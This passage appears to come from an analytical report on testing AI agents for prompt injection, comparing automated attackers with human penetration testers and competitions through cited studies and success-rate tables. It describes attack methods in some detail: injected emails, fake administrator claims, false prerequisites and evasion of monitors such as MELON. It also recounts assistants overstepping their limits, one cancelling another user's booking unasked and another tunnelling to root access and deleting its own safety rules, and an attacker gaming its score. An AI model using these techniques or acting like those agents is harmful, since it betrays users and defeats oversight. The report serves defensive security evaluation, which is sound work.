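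That is a serious problem when the target is well defended, because almost every attack fails at first. *PISmith* (2026) presents an attacker designed for this situation. Its training encourages varied output until attacks begin to work, and adjusts how much weight each result carries. The attacker often did better than TAP and a similar search method on 13 datasets of questions and long documents.

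Nasr and colleagues gave an attacker they had trained the methods section of the paper describing each defence, then let it revise each attack over five rounds. Against a defence called Data Sentinel, the attacker did badly at first, found a few attacks that partly worked, and then improved quickly.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Between them, the two methods achieved attack success rates of about 90% or higher against ten of the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported rates near zero. Some of the defences add instructions or markers to the prompt, and others retrain the model, filter its input, or check it with information that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

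For defences against prompt injection in agents, the researchers ran evolutionary search on 80 AgentDojo scenarios with a budget of 800 queries each. These are some of the results:

| Model | Added defence | Static attack | Search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard, an input filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MELON, which runs the agent twice | 0% | 89% | 20 |
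| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Spotlighting, which marks off text | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, trained to resist injection | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |

A company that tested an undefended GPT-5 Mini with AgentDojo's stock attack would have recorded a perfect score, but the search found attacks that hijacked the model in three quarters of the scenarios.

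Part of that rise comes from having more tries, since the static column is for a single stock attack. The study doesn't separate this from the effect of adapting, which would require a comparison with something like 800 different fixed attacks. Still, the query counts hint at where adapting helped. The search tests eight attacks per round, so the typical success against undefended Gemini came in the second round, when there was little to learn from. Against GPT-5 Mini it came in the eighth round, or the 14th with MELON added, which looks more like the result of adaptation.

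The headline success rates also depend on the model being defended. With GPT-5 Mini, the search's success rate never exceeded 81% under any defence. The paper concludes that defences which only change the prompt do not make models more robust, but Spotlighting cut the rate for GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. All these models date from 2025, though refined attacks still succeeded in some of Anthropic's 2026 test scenarios for Opus 5.

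Most searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues suspect that several parallel searches would make better use of a large number of queries than one long search, partly because results varied a lot between runs. The search tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and fake system messages, but the researchers saw no completely new strategy on a quick look. It was good at fitting known tricks to a particular task, which a static library cannot do. As a group, human entrants in a contest run for the same study did better than the search.

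Automated attacks also succeed more often when the attacker model has information about the defence. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the data, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again. Without a description of MELON, the search beat it on a Llama model 76% of the time. With one, the attacker model wrote attacks that took effect only in the original run, and the search succeeded 95% of the time. A company that tests its own agent should therefore include a description of the agent's defences in the attacker model's instructions, since a determined outsider may work them out.

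Nasr and colleagues left out an important group of defences, such as the well-known CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside data. An injected email can't add a step to a finished plan, so the attack would certainly have failed against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios. They work only for some tasks and make the agent less useful. Nasr and colleagues broke the 12 defences they tested, but that isn't evidence that every defence fails.

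### When the attacker games its score

An automated attacker improves whatever its score measures, which may not be what the tester wanted. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they tested StruQ, a model trained to keep instructions separate from data. They scored the attacker on how likely the model was to output a particular phrase. The attacker soon learned to repeat the phrase many times. This raised the score because language models have a well-known tendency to continue a repetition, but it revealed almost nothing about the defence.

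The researchers checked every reported success by hand to rule out cases like this, and found other attacks that beat StruQ. A company that skips this check might run an automated attacker overnight and get a long list of attacks that only exploit its judge.

### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent in Atlas, a web browser in public use. The agent can click, type and visit pages for the user.

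The attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has more information than an outside attacker or a customer testing an agent built on an OpenAI model.

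According to OpenAI, the attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. In the published example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and sends the chief executive a resignation letter on the user's behalf.

OpenAI also claims that the attacker found new strategies that didn't appear in its human red teaming or in outside reports. This claim is hard to assess because OpenAI doesn't describe the strategies or say how many there were, how much time the human testers had, or how often the attacks succeeded. The published example uses a standard form of injection, instructions hidden in an email, although its result is memorable.

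The claim doesn't necessarily conflict with what Nasr and colleagues saw, because OpenAI trained one of its most capable models as the attacker, with a lot of computing power and access to the target's reasoning. "New" also means only that one company's testers hadn't tried a strategy, which could still be a variation on an old idea. It is reasonable to believe the attacker added to what the human testers had found, but the claim doesn't show that OpenAI could have done without the testers.

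OpenAI retrained the browser agent on the attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. It plans to keep repeating this cycle because it considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### An agent that runs the whole campaign

Somebody still has to choose the attack methods, connect them to the target and sort the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that the security company Dreadnode has built for this work. The operator states the goals in plain language. The agent then picks from more than 45 attack methods and 450 transforms, runs the attacks, and writes a report with severity ratings.

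In Dreadnode's test, the agent attacked Meta's Llama Scout model with 68 harmful or discriminatory requests. It used TAP and two other adaptive methods, one of which builds up to the request over several turns. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks, averaging 11 or 12 attempts each, without anyone writing code. Dreadnode reports an attack success rate of 85%.

The paper's own figures don't fully support that 85% rate, which corresponds to 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks. The paper labels only 401 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and the other 253 as refusals. The remaining 152 findings therefore seem to be refusals, and 152 is also exactly the number that the agent rated as low severity. The success rates for the three methods, 96%, 100% and 100%, can't average 85% either, so they must count something else.

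The same model wrote the attacks and judged them, so the two roles are likely to share mistakes. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that automated judges can exaggerate severity, and the system lets a person correct its labels. They didn't compare the agent's choices with an expert's, and they give no measurements for the "weeks" of manual work that the agent is supposed to replace.

Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* gives further caveats. Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current models. A full assessment would take days. Dheekonda told the outlet that the agent sometimes refuses to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model treats them as harmful. He also said that skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, new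 combinations of exploits, and systems with little history of attacks.

That list covers much of what a penetration test of an agent involves. The Llama Scout test involved only jailbreaks, with no mailbox, tools or permissions. Dreadnode lists attacks on tools and groups of agents among the system's features, but the case study doesn't show how well those attacks work.

The agent also produces many findings to triage. It rated 232 as critical, more than three on average for each of the 68 requests, so many must be different routes to the same harmful answer. Help Net Security warns that a company could easily mistake a dashboard full of such findings for security.

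### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

A large collection of successful attacks can be even more repetitive. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how this repetition affects repairs. Developers often collect the injections that work against an agent and retrain it to resist them, so a bigger collection should make the agent more secure.

The researchers used two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small model. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both with three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. In the worst case, attacks succeeded on 47.5% of the test tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, compared with 27.5%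 against the other.

They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a second way of retraining, in which the model imitates records of correct behaviour. They also tested PIPETTE, an attacker of their own. The table gives each retrained model's worst result:

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
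| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models but produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. However, there were only 40 test tasks, so each accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Chance could produce the gap in the first row, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and in the other rows PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two tasks. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages would probably be lower for ordinary tasks.

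He and colleagues think the two attackers kept reusing a few strategies. For example, once an attacker finds it can hijack the agent by claiming that the user's task is finished, it earns the same reward for making that claim on a hundred other tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their attacker could game such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

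PIPETTE tries to measure differences in strategy. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The program reduces these descriptions to a short list of basic strategies and rebuilds the list as the attacks accumulate. For each new attack, another model rates how fully the list already explains it, on a scale that the program converts to run from 0 to 1. The attacker then earns an extra reward:

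coverage reward = success × (1 − share already explained)

A failed attack gets no extra reward. A successful attack gets an extra 0.1 if the list explains it almost completely (a score of 0.9) and 0.8 if the list barely explains it (0.2), so the attacker no longer gains much by changing the capital letters.

PIPETTE collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either rival, and its attacks produced the most robust agent in every row of the table. So a large collection is not a disadvantage if it covers enough strategies. The researchers are cautious about the cause because the collections also differed in other ways and nobody has checked the model's ratings of strategies against human judgement.

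The full PIPETTE system, which also includes a better retraining method, reduced attack success on the same 40 tasks to 0–10% on three models, even when attackers had about 250 tries per task. But a small model, with 4 billion parameters, wrote those attacks. Its evolutionary search hijacked an 8-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign in only 12.5% of tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write attacks and reached 96% against the 70-billion-parameter version. The two studies used different tasks, and small models often fail to carry out an attacker's instructions, so the gap has several possible causes. Still, a report that an agent resisted "adaptive attacks" means little unless it includes the attacking model's name and the query budget.

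Sorting attacks by strategy, as PIPETTE does, could also replace some of a penetration tester's triage, though a person would still have to check whether two strategies exploit the same flaw.

### The example assistant under an adaptive attacker

To test the example assistant this way, the company needs a copy that it can run hundreds of times, with a test mailbox, invented customers and a way to reset everything between attempts. It also has to steer the search away from the known template, which works immediately, because a search that stops at its first success would find no other attacks. The company could reject attacks that resemble the template, or reward new strategies as PIPETTE does.

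An adaptive attacker should be good at finding flaws like the disguised step. Nasr and colleagues report a successful attack that presented the attacker's task as a prerequisite for the user's own request, and they call this a common technique. A search that began with crude instructions in a supplier's email could plausibly arrive at a false booking requirement within a couple of hundred attempts.

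For that to happen, somebody has to set up a situation in which an employee asks for a visit and the attacker controls the supplier's email. The attacker's goal also has to include sending internal details to the supplier, who is a legitimate recipient. If the tester asks only for an attack that sends them to a stranger's address, the assistant may resist every attempt, and the tester will report that it is secure. The tester can put a unique code in each internal document, so that a simple program can find the codes in outgoing mail. A critic can give an attempt partial credit when the assistant asks the employee about the false requirement but doesn't send anything.

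A successful attack would prove that the flaw exists, but not how soon an outsider would find it. The company's automated attacker can read the assistant's tool calls after every attempt, while a real attacker sees only the emails that come back and risks being noticed by an employee with each new attempt.

The poisoned calendar entry needs more preparation because a single attempt spans two sessions. If the score depends only on whether the assistant emails out customer data, nearly every early attempt will score zero. A better score would give some credit for a saved note, more if the assistant uses the note in the second session, and full credit only for the leak.

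The attacker might also learn to earn partial credit by getting the assistant to save harmless notes, so only a leak should count as a success. The program must also erase the assistant's memory after every attempt. Otherwise a note from the twelfth invitation could cause a leak during the thirteenth, and the tester would attribute the leak to the wrong invitation. With this preparation, an adaptive attacker has a fair chance of finding the flaw. But, as with a custom benchmark scenario, whoever designs the test has already guessed where the flaw is, and the program only shows that an attack works.

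Adapting the attack helps little in finding the ignored access level, because there is no wording to improve, or the unchecked command, which a code scan still finds faster.

An adaptive attacker, however, might find the chain the scanners would miss. The tester could let it send email from outside, give it the goal of creating a harmless file on the company's server, and score each attempt by how far it gets: whether the assistant follows the email, calls the script tool, and passes on a file name the attacker chose. OpenAI's claim about attacks that run for tens of steps is some reason to think this could work. The tester would still have to realize that someone who can only send email might target the server.

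## How human testers work and what they find

Human testers usually start with the harm an attacker might want to do. This can lead them to suspect that someone with only an email address might be trying to reach the server. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend this order after years of testing at Microsoft, where they choose a possible harm and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. A tester who starts from a list of attack techniques is more likely to find attacks that work but don't matter.

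### The stages of an engagement

In a professional engagement, a company pays testers to attack one system for an agreed period. The two sides settle the scope and rules first. *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026), an article by ZwillGen, a law firm that tests agents, lists what they must agree on: test accounts, environments, limits on data, prohibited actions, conditions for stopping, and a procedure for urgent findings.

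Stopping conditions matter more for an agent than for a website, because an agent may do things that nobody asked for. ZwillGen describes a news story about an Australian gym member who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant tried a cancellation function on another member's booking, which moved its user up the waiting list. A tester who gives an agent a loosely worded goal on a live system could cause similar damage.

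Next, the testers map the agent's tools, permissions, saved state and connections to other services. They often find that the agent can do more than its makers intended. A feature for inspecting files or installing a helper program may look harmless until somebody combines it with another tool.

The testers then form hypotheses about what could go wrong in this particular business. Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to do this for its Comet browser before launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the firm guided its work with a threat model, a structured account of what attackers might want and how they could get it. The testers demonstrated four prompt injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail through the browser's assistant.

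Some tests contain no attack text. ZwillGen sometimes gives an agent a goal, withholds part of the information on how to reach it, blocks the obvious method and watches what the agent does. The agent may ask for help or stop, or it may treat the block as a technical problem and try to get around it.

When an attack works, testers look for what else it lets them do. In one Microsoft operation, they used injections in a language with little training data to learn about the system's internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the system write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the testers wrote these injections by hand.

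Testers also have to show what harm an attack could do without causing it, for example by retrieving one fake customer record instead of copying the database. ZwillGen keeps the prompts, the agent's plans, tool calls, logs, configuration changes and screenshots so that the client can reproduce each finding.

In their report, the testers then explain what a realistic attacker could achieve, whom the attack would affect and which controls failed. ZwillGen distinguishes between ordinary vulnerabilities, unsafe model behaviour, defects in the code that coordinates the agent, and risky product design, because each needs a different repair. For example, a developer can fix a vulnerable endpoint, but an approval screen that shows too little information needs a redesign.

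After the repairs, the testers try their attacks again. One attempt may be enough to confirm that a developer has fixed a bug in the code. An injection takes more attempts to retest because it may work only some of the time. If an attack used to work one time in five, it would still fail ten times in a row 11% of the time without any repair, and it takes 14 failures to bring that chance below 5%. The testers should also vary the wording, since a filter that blocks only the email in their report would pass a retest that used the same email.

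### From the chat window to root access

An earlier version of ZwillGen's article, from July 2026, describes one chain of faults in detail. It appears on Mondaq, which carries articles by law firms. The testers targeted a consumer assistant for everyday tasks and began with only the chat window that any user has.

1. They asked the assistant to run commands in its own environment. It did, because the chat interface offered this almost as a standard feature.
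2. The assistant lacked administrator permissions, and its first route to the outside network failed. It tried one tunnelling service after another until the testers had a terminal with root access, which means full administrator control, inside its cloud container (the isolated environment in which it ran).
3. The assistant's identity and safety rules were in plain text files that its own account could change. The testers removed the rules.
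4. They told the altered assistant to examine its network, files and cloud settings. It installed the tools it needed and wrote a plan for further attacks, which the testers did not carry out.
5. They had it write a message with hidden instructions, designed to hijack another user's agent.

On the way, the testers collected internal credentials and private keys as evidence.

This is the testers' own account, and it doesn't name the product. ZwillGen revised the article on 28 August and removed the root-level case without explanation. Client confidentiality could explain the removal as easily as doubts about the facts. The introduction also describes an assistant turned into a tool for attacking other users, which is somewhat more than the steps demonstrate. They end with a plan nobody carried out and a proof-of-concept message.

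If the account is accurate, it shows how far a person can follow a single lead. But the first step took no special skill, and a scanner that prompted the assistant to run a harmless command would probably have found the same opening. The testers were struck by how little they had to do, since the assistant debugged its own failures and worked around obstacles. An attacking program built on a similar model could plausibly do some of the same work, so the case is weaker evidence for the value of human skill than it first appears.

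### Faults that testers keep finding

NVIDIA's red team spent six months testing agents, most of which people reached through a chat service. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists the faults that kept recurring:

- People on the internal network could use an agent that held somebody else's credentials.
- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing restricted the agent's outgoing network connections.
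- The agent could read passwords and access keys in plain text.

The first was the most common. Testers often got an agent to comply just by claiming to be an administrator or to be debugging it. Even where the network was closed, they could often get credentials out through the chat window by leading the agent to reveal them in small steps.

The same team found that agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Strict network limits also slowed the team by forcing it to work entirely through the agent, which sometimes began refusing requests. The testers then had to restart or manipulate the session.

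ZwillGen's testers also found exposed secrets, overly broad tools and safety rules that existed only as instructions to the model. They warn that an agent seeking human approval may split a serious action into steps that each look routine, or word its request so narrowly that the user doesn't realize what they are approving. A company that relies on users to confirm outgoing mail should therefore have the confirmation screen tested too.

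By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products. One, a video-processing AI application, used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. Without any prompt, a crafted video file could make the server send requests to internal addresses, an attack known as request forgery. A scanner that checks version numbers might well have flagged the old component, but somebody still had to show that an uploaded file could exploit it. In another case, a model usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the testers put them in an image.

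Both attacks were simple, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often worked as well as methods that calculate an attack from a model's internals. They don't report how many findings were of each type, or how many came from manual work rather than PyRIT. Only one of their five case studies is a conventional break-in. The others concern harmful content, scams, users in distress and gender bias.

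Microsoft's team argues that testing needs emotional intelligence and knowledge of other cultures, but these matter much less for a database tool that ignores access levels than for a chatbot that talks to a grieving user. The team also says people are needed to decide which risks matter, design attacks on the whole system, and judge replies on specialised subjects, and these reasons apply directly to agents. Because Microsoft has too many products for fully manual testing to be practical, the team's human testers already use automation.

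### Open competitions

In an open competition, organisers set up simulated agents, and members of the public attack them for prizes. The security company Gray Swan hosted two large competitions on its platform, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of the earlier competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports the results of the later one.

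| | 2025 agent challenge | 2026 indirect-injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacker | A user, or an outsider who plants text | An outsider who plants text |

In one scenario of the 2025 challenge, an agent acted as a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients. Its instructions allowed it to look up only the current user's records, and participants had to make it reveal somebody else's. The example assistant had a similar problem when it ignored an access level. However, the participants had an advantage over a penetration tester because the organisers told them exactly what to steal.

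Participants broke every model in every scenario at least once. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat. Automated judges gave the first verdict, and participants could appeal to human experts.

The 2026 competition set a harder task. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its final reply to the user. A program checked the action and a model judged the reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Newer models have since replaced both.

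These rates are low partly because they include drafts. Participants could test attacks freely and submit the promising ones for judging. Across all models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions.

The conditions also made attacks easier than real ones in some ways and harder in another. Participants could read the conversation up to the point of the injection and knew which action they had to trigger, and the organisers asked for the vendors' extra filters to be off. But each attack had to work in a single turn, so participants could not mislead an agent gradually, as NVIDIA's testers did.

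Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, emphasises that successful attacks kept coming at a steady rate. Dziemian works for Gray Swan, which sells testing and monitoring for agents. The observation is accurate, but someone with a reusable template can keep adding successes without finding anything new, much as the automated attackers in the PIPETTE study did. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, and between them these attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

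Competitions are still one of the better ways to test a model that resists all known attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes this case, arguing that real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and adapt them to their targets, so evaluations have to keep changing too.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the 2026 competition, the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models, plus two that weren't in the competition. The attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

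Attacks rarely transferred in the other direction. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on it 1% to 5% of the time. The researchers suggest that only attacks that exploit something basic about how models follow instructions get past strong safety training, while cruder tricks work on weaker models.

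The 44% to 81% range comes from only 44 attacks, so the margin of error at the lower end is about 15 percentage points either way, and more if several attacks were versions of one idea. These rates may also be exaggerated because participants could develop an attack on an easy model and then adapt it to a harder one. Some of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 may therefore have been first developed on the models they later "carried over" to. The low rates in the other direction are more reliable because they come from many more attacks.

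The result matters when a company chooses where to get its test attacks. Attacks collected because they worked on weak models would mostly fail against a strong one, so the company could get a clean report even if its agent were vulnerable to other attacks. Attacks that beat a strong model are worth trying on all other models.

### One system in depth, or many attackers

A competition collects attacks from hundreds of people under similar conditions, so it can compare models and show how varied attacks are. Its agents use simulated tools, so participants can't find flaws in a company's own tools, such as a script tool that passes file names to the server without checking them. In a penetration testing engagement, a few people study one real system and can follow a lead from an email to a script to a stored password. They can explain how that system fails, but not whether another model would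 do better.

Some studies fall in between. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks probing live agents that had memory and could use email and a shared chat server. The researchers were looking for failures nobody had anticipated, and had no fixed set of tasks or client's product to examine.

### Weaknesses of human testing

The results depend on who does the testing. In the 2026 competition, the 50 most active participants, about one in nine, made roughly 88% of the attempts and had roughly 88% of the successes, so they differed from the rest in persistence at least as much as in skill. Talent seems to matter for the most reusable attacks, since each of the four templates that worked in the most scenarios came from a single person. A company that hires two testers can't easily tell in advance whether they are this persistent or talented.

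Human results are also hard to repeat, partly because testers differ and partly because an attack that works once may fail the next time. When the competition's researchers reran successful attacks on the models those attacks had already beaten, many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Each rerun was a single attempt, so these figures are rough too. A tester's report should therefore state how many times each attack was tried and how many times it worked.

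Human testers also cover only a small sample. In a week, they may try attacks on two or three of a company's many business processes. Even if they find nothing, the untested processes could still be vulnerable.

Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date quickly. Of the attacks collected in the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. An update can also make a model more vulnerable, so a company can't assume that last year's results overstate the current risk. Findings about code and permissions stay valid longer, because a missing access check stays missing until a developer adds it, whichever model the agent uses.

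Agent testing also requires two kinds of knowledge, and few people have both. In the root-level case, the testers had to understand cloud containers and account permissions as well as how an agent behaves when something blocks its way. A competition entrant can do well knowing only how agents behave, while a traditional network tester may know only the infrastructure. Novee claims that most skilled testers never learned prompt injection, which is believable because the field is only a few years old.

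### One week with the example assistant

Suppose the company hires two testers for five days. On Monday, it gives them logins for a clerk and a manager, an outside email address, the source code, and a copy of the assistant with invented customers. They agree to stop if the assistant contacts anyone real. They also talk to an employee who arranges visits to suppliers. By evening, they have mapped the system and found that strangers can put text into the mailbox and the calendar, that notes survive between sessions, and that the database tool uses one powerful account for everybody.

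On Tuesday, one tester logs in as a clerk, asks for a customer's payment details and gets them. The other reads the script tool's code, notices the unchecked command and confirms the flaw by making the server create a harmless file. They also email the known template to the assistant, which follows its instructions. Competent testers should almost always find these three flaws.

The disguised step depends more on the testers. They know from Monday's conversation that suppliers often ask for information before confirming a visit. On Wednesday, they pose as a supplier and email the assistant different versions of such a request. Sometimes the assistant checks with the employee first, but eventually one version gets it to send internal details. They send that version ten times and it works six times, which is enough to prove the flaw, but the true success rate could be anywhere between about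 26% and 88%. Testers who had asked about invoices instead of visits might have found a different flaw, or none.

On Thursday morning, they combine the supplier's email with the unchecked command. If this works, an outsider can run commands on the company's server, and they report it to the company that day under the procedure for urgent problems. They spend the afternoon on the calendar. Each attempt takes an invitation, a look at the saved notes, a second session and a reset, so they may manage only a dozen. They have a good chance of finding the poisoned calendar entry because the map led them to it, but of the five flaws, it is the one they are most likely to run out of time to find.

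On Friday, they write the report and list what they didn't test, such as the manager's access to contracts.

A month later, the testers return for the retest. They verify the new access check and the repaired script tool in about an hour. To address the disguised step, the company has added a screen where the employee approves each outgoing email. The testers have to check that the screen shows the internal details in the message as well as the recipient, because an employee who sees only the name of the supplier they wanted to visit will click "approve".

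## Direct comparisons of automated and human testing

Only a test in which people and software attack the same system can show whether software would have matched the two people who spent a week on the example assistant. A few researchers have run such a test or something close to it, and their main results disagree. A crowd of contestants beat an automated search, people who used scripts solved more puzzles than people who worked by hand, and an AI agent finished second in a field that included ten professionals. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers set up each comparison.

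### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, both sides attack the same targets, under the same rule for success, with the same information and the same budget.

To compare automated and human testing fairly, researchers have to assign the targets and methods. If testers choose for themselves, those who choose automation may also be more skilled or persistent, and researchers would then mistake the effect of their skill for an effect of the software.

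The rule for success has to specify what the attacker must achieve and what proves it, as *GreyZone* (2026) argues for automated red-teaming services. Success rates alone are also a limited measure, because companies buy penetration tests to learn about distinct flaws. According to *AutoPI* (2026), developers of leading automated attackers judge the variety of their attacks by inspection or use unpublished strategies, so nobody can compare coverage between methods.

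Human and automated testers seldom get the same information. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examined the instructions each receives. People usually get a simple interface and some context, and work out their own attacks, while automated testers need detailed descriptions of attack methods. But people are at a disadvantage because automated testers often receive a score after each attempt, whereas organisers usually evaluate people's results afterwards.

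Budgets are the hardest to equalise because an attempt takes a person minutes, while running a program's attempt costs cents. Equal numbers of attempts favour people, who can think for as long as they like before each one, while equal hours favour programs. Counting queries during the test also leaves out preparation. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) estimates that training GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, takes as much computing power as fine-tuning a frontier model.

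### The 29 shared scenarios

Nasr and colleagues ran an evolutionary search that made up to 800 queries per scenario, and also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. The two overlapped on 29 scenarios, each combining an AgentDojo task with a particular model and, in most cases, a defence.

Together, the entrants broke all 29 scenarios, while the automated search broke 20 (69%). Three entrants attempted all 29. The best of them broke about 22 (75%), and the search did better than the other two.

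The 100% is the human entrants' combined score. A scenario counted as broken if anyone broke it, and up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search had a single run. A large group can score close to 100% even if each member rarely succeeds. For example, if 200 people each have an independent 2% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%.

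The query counts have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues describe people as more efficient because the best participant needed as few as 50 queries, but if 200 people make 50 queries each, the group has used 10,000.

More runs would probably have helped the search too, since its results varied a lot from one run to the next.

Other conditions favoured the search. When the defence was a filter, the search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Entrants didn't know which model they were attacking or that it might have a defence. To score, they also had to get the agent to complete the user's task, but the comparison counts only whether it completed the attacker's task. Shorter attacks earned more points, so entrants spent some of their effort trimming text.

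The individual scores are a better guide to what a company could buy, since it would hire one or two testers, not 500. The best individual and the search differed by only two scenarios, which could easily be luck. The three people who chose to attempt every scenario aren't typical entrants, and they didn't spread their effort evenly. This search, built on a 2025 model, was probably about as good as one persistent contestant.

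Regardless of how fair the contest was, there were nine scenarios in which a person found an attack and the search found nothing. A company that had relied on the search alone would have had no sign of a problem in any of them.

Success rates per submission don't show whether human or automated testing was better. In one scenario, 28.8% of submissions worked against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 43.7% worked when the defence Spotlighting protected it. The rate was more likely higher with the defence because people reused attacks they had already perfected, or because different people took part, than because the defence made the agent so much easier to hijack.

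### A 2026 model as the attacker

The search relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since outperformed. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared human attacks with those of an automated attacker of the same name, built on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. During training, GPT-Red attacked a varied group of models that were learning to resist it.

The comparison used scenarios from Gray Swan's indirect-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The researchers replaced each entrant's attack with a new one written by a model. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack, with no access to the target, did about as well as people on average, and it did better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did best, "substantially outperforming human red-teamers", though the text gives no percentages for this comparison.

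The human attacks in this comparison were stored from a competition. Their writers could test them during the competition but couldn't revise them for this experiment, whereas GPT-Red could try drafts on GPT-5.1 and learn from the results. Any stored attack written for another model would be at a further disadvantage, because attacks often fail to transfer between models. Averaging also puts the human testers at a disadvantage because it includes their weaker attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues credited the crowd with the best attack anyone found.

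The result for GPT-5.5 without access to the target is more informative, because neither side could adapt its attack during the experiment. It suggests that a general-purpose 2026 model can write an injection about as good as the average one from a competition if someone has already chosen the goal and where to put the injection. Wallace and colleagues note that GPT-Red isn't necessarily better than people in general, who may find scenarios or types of attack that it didn't.

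A later test shows why stored attacks are a poor substitute for human testers. When the researchers replayed the human attacks against GPT-5.6, all of them failed, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red's success rate was below 4%. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and no person wrote new attacks for the test. The human attacks were out of date, so their failure is weak evidence of how well the same people would do with new ones.

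GPT-Red also attacked a real agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talked to customers on Slack. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. In the published attack on the price, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator, a trick NVIDIA's human testers also used. This is good evidence that an automated attacker with a given goal can get a deployed agent to cause harm. Since the experiment had no human testers, it doesn't show whether humans would have needed more time or found other problems.

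### Scripts and typing on Crucible

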